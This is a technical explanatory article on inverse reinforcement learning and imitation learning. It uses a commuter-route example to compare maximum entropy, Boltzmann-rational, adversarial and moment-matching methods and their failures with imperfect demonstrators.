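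*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extends this result to sequences of decisions with random outcomes. It describes a game in which nature chooses behaviour that matches the known averages but makes the predictor do as badly as possible. The result is strong for a predictor that knows only averages, but a learner that watches Driver A also sees her individual trips. After a fortnight of Route 5, counting routes would predict her commute far better than the averages alone. But counts for one commute don't predict her trips to other places, and learned weights are useful for those.

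### When outcomes are random

A road network is close to deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation in 2008 for worlds with chance events. It multiplies the exponential of a trajectory's reward by the probability of the transitions along it, then rescales. The approximation can treat lucky outcomes as if the agent had chosen them.

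Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an agent that can take a slow, certain path to a goal or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and ends in disaster the other half. The goal has a reward of 1 and the disaster −100, without discounting. The safe trajectory has a weight of exp(1), the successful shortcut ½exp(1), and the failed one almost zero. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of ⅔, ⅓ and almost zero. The model therefore predicts that the agent will take the shortcut a third of the time and almost always succeed when it does, which no real policy can achieve.

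Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the 2008 formula a cleaner derivation. They showed that, among all distributions that match the features, the formula gives the one closest to what the transition probabilities alone would produce, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The derivation does not remove the shortcut problem, because the formula is the same. They also found that the published algorithms compute the expected visits only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them, and that an exact algorithm learned better rewards in their experiments.

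The 2010 paper changes the quantity to maximise. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each action, given what the agent knows when it acts:

H = E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

Ordinary entropy also counts the uncertainty in what happens next, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy leaves that part out. Its solution has the form

Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

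V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a),

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)),

where s′ is the next state. If V were the largest Q instead of the log of a sum, this would be value iteration, a textbook method for computing optimal policies. In the shortcut example, Q is 1 for the safe path and ½ × 1 + ½ × (−100) = −49.5 for the shortcut. The probability of taking the shortcut is about exp(−50.5), or one in 10²². In deterministic worlds, the causal version gives the same probabilities as the 2008 formula.

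Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the new version on a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that was optimal for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. Maximum-margin planning learned a cost function whose best controller performed poorly under the true cost, because no cost function made the demonstrated features optimal. Maximum causal entropy learned a cost function whose best controller did better than the demonstrations. According to the paper, this controller is guaranteed to be no worse than the demonstrator when costs are quadratic. The driver who likes bridges and tolls shows that the commute has no such guarantee. The helicopter's errors also came from added random noise, which is the kind of error the method assumes.

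### An expert without mistakes

The formula has trouble with an expert who is exactly optimal. For example, a commuter who takes Route 1 every morning averages no bridges and no tolls, but any finite weights give the other routes some probability, so the model's averages are always too high. Route 1 has a probability of 85% with weights of −1, 98% with −2 and 99.7% with −3. Making the weights more negative always improves the fit, so they diverge to minus infinity.

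This happens whenever the expert's average is on the boundary of the achievable set. The direction of the weights can still be informative, but their size is not, and the limiting model gives zero probability to any trip off that part of the boundary. One later trip on Route 5 would again produce an infinite score. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey avoid the problem by assuming that the modelled distribution gives every action some probability, and note that a small tolerance in the matching condition would handle the remaining cases. For the commuter on Route 1, a tolerance of 0.1 in each average produces weights of about −1.25 and gives her route a probability of 91%.

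A tolerance is equivalent to a penalty on the size of the weights, so it is easy to add. But when the expert is perfect, the designer's choice of tolerance determines the strength of the learned preferences.

### A rival model and its label bias

The taxi study compared maximum entropy with an older probabilistic model that works one decision at a time. In that model, the probability of an action is

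P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q\*(s,a)),

where Q\*(s,a) is the total reward from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir used this model in 2007 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Their method applies Bayes' rule to the possible rewards and returns a probability distribution over them. Maximum entropy instead produces one reward and a distribution over trajectories.

Keeping a whole distribution over rewards is a sound way to represent ambiguity, though Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments. It does not solve Driver A's problem. Her commute has a single decision, so the action-based model and the maximum entropy model coincide, and with more mornings of data, the Bayesian answer concentrates on the same −0.275. Ziebart and colleagues object that, in longer problems, finding the best weights for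 the action-based model is not a convex problem, so a search can settle on weights that are not the best. The fitted model is also not guaranteed to match the expert's reward.

Their 2008 paper adds an objection to how action-based models assign probabilities to paths. In an example with three equally good paths from A to B, paths 1 and 2 share a road before splitting, while path 3 is separate from the start. Both directions at the first fork lead to equally good outcomes, so the action-based model gives each a probability of 50%. Paths 1 and 2 then divide the shared road's 50% between them, so each gets 25%, while path 3 gets 50%. Maximum entropy gives each path a third. On the way back from B, the forks come in a different order, so the action-based probabilities change even though the paths and their rewards are the same.

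This flaw is called label bias, a term from the study of sequence-labelling models. Paths compete for probability only at the junctions where they separate, so a path that passes few junctions has an advantage. As a result, the path with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving data from the 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it the start and destination of each trip. The second column of the table shows how much of the distance driven lay on the predicted route. The third shows how many trips shared at least 90% of their distance with the prediction, and the last shows the average log-probability of the routes taken.

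| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, likeliest path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, best path under its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The improvements are statistically significant at the 1% level but modest for route prediction, at 3.5 percentage points over maximum-margin planning and about 1 over the best action-based result. The difference in the last column is larger. If its logarithms are natural, the maximum entropy model gave the routes drivers took, on a geometric average, nearly three times the probability that the action-based model gave them.

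The distance figures test the learned reward as an input to a planner, because in a deterministic network the most likely path under maximum entropy is also the path with the highest reward. For Driver A, that planner would predict Route 1 and match none of the distance she drove. Only the log-probability tests how the method spreads probability over other routes, which is the part that deals with imperfect drivers. Maximum-margin planning has no log-probability figure because it produces no probabilities.

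Almost half of the test trips differed from the predicted route over more than 10% of their distance. Some of the gap came from missing information. When Ziebart and colleagues later added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion, they reported that the predictions matched 82.6% of the distance, and that 61.0% of trips matched over at least 90% of their distance.

The experiment also departed from the theory by spreading probability over a fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of all possible paths. The authors did this to save time and limit the number of loops.

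### Mistakes as noise

The exponential formula models error as well as providing a way to choose among matches. Economists and psychologists use the same formula to describe noisy choice, and an agent that follows it is usually called Boltzmann-rational. Such an agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably it chooses the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches optimality. If Driver A's true weights are −1 and −1, the fitted weights amount to β = 0.275, which describes a very erratic driver, even though she never varies.

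The theory implies that mistakes become exponentially rarer as the reward they lose increases. That is plausible for slips, since people take more care when more is at stake. It is much less plausible for a commuter who has never heard of the faster road, because she is equally likely to make her mistake every day, however much time she loses. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes explicit the assumption that departures from the reward are uniform random noise, with no systematic bias.

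Likelihood fitting also tends to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, identify this as the main difficulty in learning from several imperfect demonstrators, since people often visit states for reasons other than the states' value. They analyse a maximum entropy estimator that is given a separate, fixed β for each demonstrator, based on how suboptimal that person is, and prove that this information does not always correct the bias. They construct data sets that contain enough information to recover almost exactly the rewards that make the ideal policy optimal. On the same data, the ideal policy falls short of optimal by at least a fixed amount under every reward the estimator can return. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often the error occurs in practice.

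### Options that are nearly the same

Maximum entropy gives equal probability to paths with equal reward, so its predictions depend on how many paths the map contains. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which two equally good paths go around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, and each has a 50% probability. Adding two more paths on the right, almost identical to the one already there, reduces the probability of going left to 25%, although the left path hasn't changed.

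The learned reward can change too. Suppose that a grid of side streets turns Route 1 into n slightly different routes, all without bridges or tolls. Driver A still takes Route 5. The matching equation becomes 3y² + 2y − n = 0, with these results:

| Versions of Route 1 | Weight per bridge or toll | Best plan under these weights | Probability of Route 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.275 | Route 1 | 24.5% |
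| 5 | 0 | all tie | 11.1% |
| 8 | +0.072 | Route 4 | 8.5% |

With eight versions, a random driver would average fewer bridges than Driver A does, so the method infers that she likes them. A planner with these weights sends her over four bridges and through four tolls. Only the level of detail in the map has changed, not her behaviour or preferences. The weights in the taxi study likewise depend partly on which paths its restricted class includes.

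Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, traces the behaviour to an axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the ratio between the probabilities of two options to depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is available. With three or more options, the ratio of the first to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third. The function that gives the ratio must therefore turn sums of differences into products, and if better options must also be more likely, only an exponential function does that. Accepting the axiom therefore means accepting the Boltzmann formula. Pitis defends the axiom as a design principle for artificial agents whose actions are truly separate, but concedes that it fails for similar or correlated actions. Routes through a street grid are highly correlated, so this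 limitation applies to them.

Bobu and colleagues tested people on the obstacle problem in an online study with 77 usable participants. In a control group that saw one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. In a second group of 37, which saw one good path on the left and three on the right, 41% went left. Based on the control group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% for the second group. Their own model, LESS, divides each path's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar paths exist, and it predicted 47.5%. The data differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. Because the second group had only 37 people and the task used a toy grid, the study is better evidence against the Boltzmann figure than for the LESS figure.

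In its strictest form, which treats paths with identical features as a single option, this correction would return Driver A's weights to −0.275 however many side streets the map has. Bobu and colleagues also used the model for inference on a robot arm, with demonstrations from 12 people. A learner cannot compute the sum over all arm movements, so it has to use a sample of them. On one of the three tasks, keeping a coffee mug away from a laptop, inference from a single demonstration varied less between samples under LESS than under Boltzmann when the samples had 100 movements or fewer. When they pooled the 12 demonstrations, inference was more stable under Boltzmann. More stable inference is not necessarily more accurate, and Bobu and colleagues leave open whether Boltzmann might be preferable when demonstrations are numerous and varied.

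These findings complicate the complaint about label bias. If paths 1 and 2 between A and B share most of their length, a traveller may well see two options, the shared road and path 3, and choose each half the time. The action-based model predicts this split, but for the wrong reason: its prediction depends on where the forks are and changes on the return trip. Even so, the maximum entropy model's prediction of one third for each path is not obviously right.

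The same weakness affects language models, because their rewards are usually learned from people's comparisons of two answers using the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula with two options. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that generated text contains many near-copies of the same answer, and reports a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that standard Bradley–Terry learning is not robust to them, meaning that adding copies can change the rewards of individual answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts a condition from voting theory that duplicates of a candidate must not change who wins. A reweighted version of the learning objective satisfies the adapted condition, provided that people's preferences change smoothly between similar answers.

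### Bringing the zeros back

When there are many options, small probabilities add up. Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, object that the exponential formula often gives non-negligible probability to actions that the expert never takes, and more of it as the number of actions grows. They replace the usual entropy with a version of Tsallis entropy. For a single decision it is

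½ Σ p(τ)(1 − p(τ)).

Its most uncertain match is linear in the features and cut off at zero:

p(τ) = max(c + w·f(τ), 0),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For Driver A, this gives Route 1 a probability of 4/11, Routes 2 and 3 each 2/11, Route 5 3/11 and Route 4 exactly zero. The result is slightly better than the exponential one, with 27% instead of 24.5% on her actual route and nothing on the least sensible alternative.

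The cut-off can also remove something the expert did. Suppose a driver takes Route 1 on nine mornings out of ten and Route 4 on the tenth, averaging 0.4 bridges and 0.4 tolls. The sparse match gives Route 1 about 64%, Route 5 33%, Routes 2 and 3 about 2% each, and Route 4 zero. The demonstrated trip on Route 4 is therefore impossible under this model, as it was under the mixtures that maximum entropy was meant to replace.

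Lee and colleagues chose a criterion that gives this only a finite penalty. They prove that their distribution has the lowest worst-case Brier score, which is half the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. The Brier penalty for the tenth morning is 0.76 out of a possible 1, whereas the log penalty is infinite.

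## Do richer features or adversarial training remove the problem?

Maximum entropy and its sparse variant each select one of the many matches for Driver A. Another approach is to add features to reduce the number of matches.

### Marking Route 5

Suppose a third feature equals 1 on Route 5 and 0 on every other route. Driver A's averages become (1,1,1). The triangle of matches shrinks to a single point, because a learner can now match her averages only by taking Route 5 every morning, as she does.

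The square of achievable averages has also become a pyramid, with Routes 1 to 4 at the corners of the base and Route 5 at the top. Her behaviour is now at a corner, so a non-degenerate reward can make it optimal, such as one that gives positive weight to the marker and zero to every other feature.

Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm finds this match. If it starts from Route 2, its first two rounds are the same as before and take the running point to (1,1,0). It would stop there without the marker, but with it the next weights are (0,0,1). The best route is then Route 5 and λ is 1, so the final mixture contains only Route 5.

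The learner now copies Driver A's choice of Route 5 exactly. If Route 5 is only a bad habit, the learner earns the same reward as one that matches her other features without ever taking that route, and less than it would on Route 1. If she takes Route 5 for the bakery, copying her is the best the learner can do. The learner can't tell from the marker which of these is true, and it needs to know in order to decide whether to copy her or plan for her. A reward for the marker also doesn't help on her trips to other places, where there is no Route 5.

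Marking Route 5 does not help with Driver B. His averages become (2,2,0), which still match any blend of his own two routes with Routes 1 and 4. If Route 2 is marked instead, which he takes half the time, only his real behaviour matches. Each independent feature adds one equation, so four independent features are enough to determine the probabilities of five routes. A city has far too many routes to mark individually, and the number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires grows with the number of features.

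### One feature for every state and action

Giving each state-action pair its own feature is more practical than giving one to each whole route. The feature expectations are then the occupancy measure, so feature matching becomes occupancy matching. In the Pittsburgh road network, this would mean about 900,000 features instead of 22.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire proved that an occupancy measure determines the policy that produced it, except in states the policy never reaches, so matching the occupancy measure leaves no other choice of policy. But their result assumes that a policy chooses each action from the current state alone, and people often remember how they got there, which can affect what they do next.

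In the network where Routes 1 to 4 pass through one junction, Driver B alternates between Routes 2 and 3, so he uses each road into and out of the junction on half his trips. The only policy with this occupancy measure picks each road with probability one half, independently at the start and at the junction, so it takes each route a quarter of the time. Half its trips are on Routes 1 and 4, which Driver B never drives.

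The learner earns the same as Driver B under any reward that adds up over states and actions. But with the same 15 minutes to spare, it would be late on one morning in four, while Driver B is never late. Adding the road already taken to the state would fix this, but recording the whole history would require a separate state for every possible history.

A learner can go wrong in more ways when the recordings lack actions. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) states that matching how often the expert visits each state does not in general produce expert-like behaviour. For example, a bus circling a ring road clockwise visits each stretch as often as one circling it anticlockwise. A learner can tell the two apart by matching the transitions between states, provided it can make the same transitions.

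### A classifier in place of a feature list

Exact occupancy matching is impractical with limited data. Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that most of the expert's occupancy values in a large environment will be zero because the sample is small. A learner that matched them exactly could never take a street that happened to be missing from the recorded trips.

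Ho and Ermon looked for a looser kind of match. They started from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, allowed any cost function c(s,a) at all, and added a penalty ψ(c) to discourage some of them. They proved that learning a cost this way and then finding the best policy for it is equivalent to choosing the policy that minimises

ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π).

Here ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, H is causal entropy, and ψ\*(x) is the largest value of c·x − ψ(c) over all cost functions c. The choice of the penalty ψ therefore determines what the learner matches.

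| Penalty on cost functions | What the learner brings close to the expert's |
|---|---|
| None | The occupancy measure, which it matches exactly |
| Infinite for anything except a weighted sum of listed features, with weights of length at most 1 | The feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method |
| Ho and Ermon's penalty, which adapts to the expert's data | The occupancy measure, compared by Jensen–Shannon divergence |

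The second row follows because the largest value of w·(μ(π) − μ_E), for weights of length at most 1, is the distance between the two lists of averages. Feature matching is thus a special case of their framework.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence in the third row is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their average. It is zero if the distributions are identical and 2 ln 2, about 1.39, if they never overlap. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still presents the method as a way to minimise this divergence.

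The learner does not need to know either occupancy measure. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Train a classifier D(s,a) to give values near 1 to the learner's records and near 0 to the expert's.
3. Treat log D(s,a) as a cost and change the policy slightly to reduce it.

Arbital describes this kind of alternation, and Ho and Ermon proved what it achieves with an ideal classifier. The classifier replaces the feature list, since it can use any difference between the learner's behaviour and the expert's.

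For Driver A, each route is one action, so we can compute the divergence directly. The last column again assumes that each bridge and toll is worth −1.

| Learner's behaviour | Distance from her averages | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¾ Route 1, ¼ Route 4 | 0 | 1.39 | −2 |
| Maximum entropy match | 0 | 0.77 | −2 |
| Route 5 always | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Route 1 always | 1.41 | 1.39 | 0 |

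Adversarial training removes the failure in the first row, where the learner matches the expert's averages without taking her route. But it gives Route 1, her best option, the worst possible score. The objective doesn't depend on how good a route is, so the learner copies a skilled expert and an unskilled one equally closely.

Ho and Ermon tested their adversarial method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk, but the experts were trained on the true cost function, so the experiments did not test an imperfect expert. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, the method almost always reached at least 0.7 on the harder tasks, whatever the number of demonstrations, and it matched the expert on the humanoid. Feature matching with a fixed feature list did well on the three simplest tasks but was consistently worse than acting at random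 on a four-legged robot. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, never exceeded 0.6 on the humanoid, though it needed fewer demonstrations than the adversarial method on a reaching task.

### Moments and what they guarantee

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats these methods as versions of one imitation game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks a function f(s,a) from some class to make the difference between the learner's expected total of f and the expert's as large as possible. Each expected total is called a moment. The game is feature matching if the class contains only weighted sums of bridges and tolls, and occupancy matching if it contains every function.

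Their guarantee depends on where the learner measures the mismatch. Suppose the task lasts T steps and the remaining mismatch is ε per step.

| What the learner matches | What it needs | Limit on how far it falls short of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards along its own trajectories | An environment to practise in | Grows with εT |
| Long-run values of actions, in the states the expert visited | Recorded demonstrations only | Grows with εT² |
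| Long-run values of actions, in the states the learner visits | An environment, and an expert who answers questions | Grows with εHT |

Abbeel and Ng's method, maximum-margin planning, maximum entropy and adversarial imitation belong in the top row, and behavioural cloning belongs in the middle row.

An example with a cliff shows the difference between εT and εT². Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a learner that makes one wrong move at the start falls off the cliff and loses 1 unit of reward at every later step. If the learner makes that move 10% of the time, its average error on the expert's records is 0.1/100 = 0.001 per step, because those records contain no steps after a fall. When it acts for itself, it loses about 0.1 × 100 = 10. A learner that compares whole trajectories would detect the steps it spends at the bottom, and with a mismatch of 0.001 it could lose at most 0.2.

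Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, these limits are relative to the expert, so they hold even when the expert is poor. The expert's skill matters only in the bottom row, where H is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. An expert who recovers slowly makes H large and weakens that row's guarantee.

For variable experts, the choice of moments can matter more than their number. In a toy drone task from the same paper, the expert sometimes passes trees on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that matches the average steering command flies straight into the tree, and asking the expert for corrections does not help, because those corrections also average out to flying straight. Swamy and colleagues chose moments that reward swerving away from a tree in either direction, and their learner got through the forest. They could choose those moments only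 because they already knew that the drone had to swerve but could go either way.

### Learned features without an opponent

Adversarial training can be unstable because the learner's reward keeps changing as the classifier does. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* avoids this by returning to the projection algorithm's weights, which are the expert's average features minus the learner's. A neural network estimates the successor features of each state and action, which are the expected discounted feature totals from that point on. Multiplying these totals by the weights shows which actions would bring the learner's averages closer to the expert's, and the algorithm adjusts a single policy to favor those actions.

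The method also learns its features. The best-performing version encoded each state so that a second network could predict the next state from the encoding and the action. In tests on ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration each and no record of the expert's actions, the method's average score was 16% higher than its competitors'. It also did almost as well with a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, while the adversarial methods did considerably worse.

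These experiments show that matching average features can work well without a hand-made feature list. They don't show how well it works with imperfect experts, since the demonstrators were agents trained for a million steps. The weights are also zero as soon as the averages match, so nothing moves the algorithm away from the first match it reaches. The paper argues that learned features will be rich enough to express the expert's reward, but acknowledges that no one can ensure this in general. Features that predict how the world changes may well omit what the expert cares about.

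### A worse teacher can be safer

The opposite error is to have too few features. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, studied a learner that observes only part of what matters to its teacher. Their example has five cells in a row, with rewards proportional to these:

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
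| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at each step. The best policy goes right as fast as possible and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. The learner has a single feature, which equals 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere.

The optimal teacher visits cell 3 once if it starts in cell 1, 2 or 3, and never if it starts in cell 4 or 5. A policy that goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2 is the mirror image of the teacher's, so it has the same average for the learner's one feature. The learner can therefore match the optimal teacher's feature average exactly while following the worst possible policy.

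Now suppose the teacher goes to cell 3 and then alternates between cells 3 and 4. No path visits cell 3 more often, and only the mirror-image path, which alternates between cells 3 and 2, visits it as often. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total rewards are as follows.

| Teacher's behaviour | Teacher's reward | Reward of the worst match |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between cells 4 and 5 | 6.20 | −6.20 |
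| Alternates between cells 3 and 4 | 2.09 | −2.09 |

The worse teacher is safer for this learner only in the worst case. If the learner tossed a coin to choose between each policy and its mirror image, it would average zero with either teacher.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call the teaching risk. Scale the true weights w\* to length 1, and let A be the table that turns the full list of features into the ones the learner observes. The teaching risk is

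ρ = max of w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

In words, it is the largest part of the true reward that lies in a direction the learner cannot observe. It is 0 if the learner observes everything relevant and 1 in the five-cell example, where the only cell with a feature has no reward. If a learner matches everything it observes, its reward differs from the teacher's by at most

ρ ‖μ_T − μ_L‖,

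where μ_T and μ_L are the full feature expectations of the teacher and the learner.

In the commute example, suppose a driver who dislikes bridges and tolls equally takes Route 1, and the learner counts only bridges. The teaching risk is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Route 3 also has no bridges, so the learner may choose it, and its four tolls place it at a distance of 4 from Route 1. The bound is then 4/√2, or about 2.83, which is exactly the reward lost by taking Route 3 instead of Route 1 when the weights have length 1.

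Missing features can also make an optimal expert look suboptimal. In the five-cell example, the optimal teacher's average for cell 3 is 0.54, which is in the interior because other policies range from 0.2 to 4.65. No non-zero weight on cell 3 therefore makes her behaviour optimal. An interior average proves that an expert is suboptimal only if the features include everything she cares about. Haug and colleagues prove that when the achievable set has a smooth boundary, any positive teaching risk makes an optimal expert look suboptimal. Sets with corners can be exceptions. The driver on Route 1, for example, still looks optimal to a learner that counts only bridges.

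They tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features, giving each learner a random partial view. Performance varied less between learners as the teaching risk fell, but many learners did well despite a high risk, so the bound is often pessimistic. They then let the teacher reveal one feature at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the risk most. This consistently worked better than revealing features at random. But the teacher must know her own weights, and people who could state their weights would have less need for inverse reinforcement learning.

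### When the learner cannot do what the expert did

Rich features cause a different difficulty when the learner cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour. Suppose the learner drives a van that is too tall for a tunnel on Route 5. If it has to match only bridges and tolls, it can reproduce Driver A's averages on the other four routes and earn −2, as she does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1.39 for every policy available to the learner, so minimising it does not favour Route 1 over Route 4. Ho and Ermon's entropy term would break the tie by making all four routes equally likely, which earns −4. A real classifier would probably reduce this effect by treating similar routes alike, but it would then be using coarser features again.

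Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) analysed this situation in general in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*. They separate the error that comes from limited data and imperfect search from the error that remains because no policy available to the learner matches the expert. With enough computation, a learner can keep its shortfall to about 3/(1 − γ) times the gap between the expert's occupancy measure and the closest one available (both scaled to add up to 1), plus a term that shrinks with more data. Their algorithm must compare every pair of policies, which is infeasible for neural networks. They also cite a proof that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to the number of candidate policies, which can be 2 to the power of the number of steps, or about a million for a task of 20 steps.

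Practical methods save effort by starting the learner's practice runs in states from the expert's demonstrations. This practice is wasted if the learner can't reach those states or can't carry on from them as the expert did. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose adding states from behaviour that the learner can manage, even if it is suboptimal. They prove that this helps when the added states cover those that the learner's best available policy would visit. They report the same pattern in simulated locomotion tasks, including a maze in which they prevented a four-legged robot from reaching some of the expert's states. The suboptimal data only supply starting points for practice, and the learner still takes its goal from the expert's demonstrations, so the method doesn't correct for flaws in the expert's behaviour.

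### Adding bad demonstrations

In *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when some demonstrations are bad. Their algorithm uses maximum entropy to choose among models that match the demonstrations, and it adjusts a weight for each demonstration during training. Demonstrations that make the model more random get less weight.

Experiments on two simple control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a two-link arm, mixed bad demonstrations with good ones. Behavioural cloning and two versions of feature matching got worse with just one bad demonstration. A method that weights each demonstration gave the bad one zero weight and kept its performance. Once bad demonstrations outnumbered good ones, every method did about as badly as a random policy. In a 5 by 5 grid, the weighted method again gave the bad demonstrations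 zero weight. Its policy was 83% accurate when those demonstrations were deliberately misleading and 92% when they were random.

These tests are small, and the designer has to decide in advance how many demonstrations to trust. Randomness is also a poor guide to quality when an expert is consistently wrong. Driver A takes Route 5 every morning, so her record contains no randomness, and a method that favours predictable demonstrations would tend to trust her more than a better driver who varies her route.

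## What happens when errors are systematic or demonstrators disagree?

If a driver misses her exit one morning in twenty, the other nineteen trips still show where she meant to go, and more trips make that clearer. But Driver A takes Route 5 every morning, so more trips only repeat the same choice.

### One record, three explanations

Suppose again that each bridge and each toll costs Driver A one unit of reward. At least three explanations fit her record.

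| Explanation | Why she takes Route 5 | Effect of moving her to Route 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | She took it on her first day and never compared it with the others | She gains 2 a morning |
| False belief | She thinks a flood has closed Route 1, and Route 5 is the best of the rest | She gains 2 a morning |
| Taste | She stops at a bakery there, which is worth 3 to her | She loses 1 a morning |

Her averages and her policy are the same in all three cases, so neither feature matching nor occupancy matching can tell them apart.

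A learner that models mistakes as random noise may become certain of the wrong answer. Suppose it is given the demonstrator's reward weights for bridges and tolls, starts with even odds on whether there is a bakery, and assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. It then predicts that she will take Route 5 on 11.5% of mornings without the bakery and 72.4% with it. Each morning on Route 5 multiplies the odds in favour of the bakery by about 6.3, so after five mornings they are nearly 10,000 to 1. The learner would reach the same conclusion if she took Route 5 out of habit and had never noticed the bakery, because it treats repeated mistakes as independent.

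### Clues in a longer path

A single choice gives the learner little information, but a longer path can give more. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together. One of the biases is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strong the discounting is. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

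For example, let k = 1, and suppose a woman is three steps from a doughnut worth 6 and five steps from a vegetarian meal worth 10. The doughnut is now worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the meal 10/6 = 1.67, so she sets off for the meal. When she reaches the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth only 3.33, so she goes in. Evans and his co-authors call an agent naive if it doesn't foresee this change of mind and sophisticated if it does. A sophisticated agent may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

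In their simulated town, a second branch of the doughnut shop is closer to the start. The naive agent's path is therefore a mistake whichever food she prefers, because a doughnut lover would have gone to the nearer branch. A learner that allows only random noise must treat the path as noise. If the learner allows for temptation, it can infer from the path that she values the vegetarian meal more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

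The model assigns a prior probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and updates it with Bayes' rule. In one test, the agent ate doughnuts on two trips out of three. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the vegetarian café, whereas a version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% chose the café as her preference. The margin of error was 7 points, which includes an even split, so this is weak evidence that the model describes how people reason. Agreement with people would not prove the model right anyway, because the agent was fictional and had no true preference to check against.

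People's explanations also depended on what they knew about the agent. When 120 people knew that the agent had accurate information and had chosen the café before, they rated explanations based on temptation highest. In another experiment, 71 people who knew neither fact more often explained the path by a false belief or a simple preference. Evans and colleagues' model also ranked those explanations above temptation.

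### Can enough behaviour settle the question?

An observer could test Driver A by putting up a sign saying that Route 1 is open. If she switches to Route 1, she probably believed, wrongly, that it was closed. But that conclusion assumes that people respond to signs by correcting their beliefs, and she might simply enjoy following signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which maps any reward to a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The learner observes only the policy π = p(R) and must infer both the planner and the reward from it.

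Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. For example, Driver A takes Route 5 under each of these four planner-reward pairs.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always takes Route 5, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the route with the highest reward | 1 for Route 5, 0 for the others |
| Takes the route with the lowest reward | −1 for Route 5, 0 for the others |
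| Keeps to the first route it tried | −1 for each bridge and toll |

Observing her in more situations would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows her whole policy, including her response to every possible sign.

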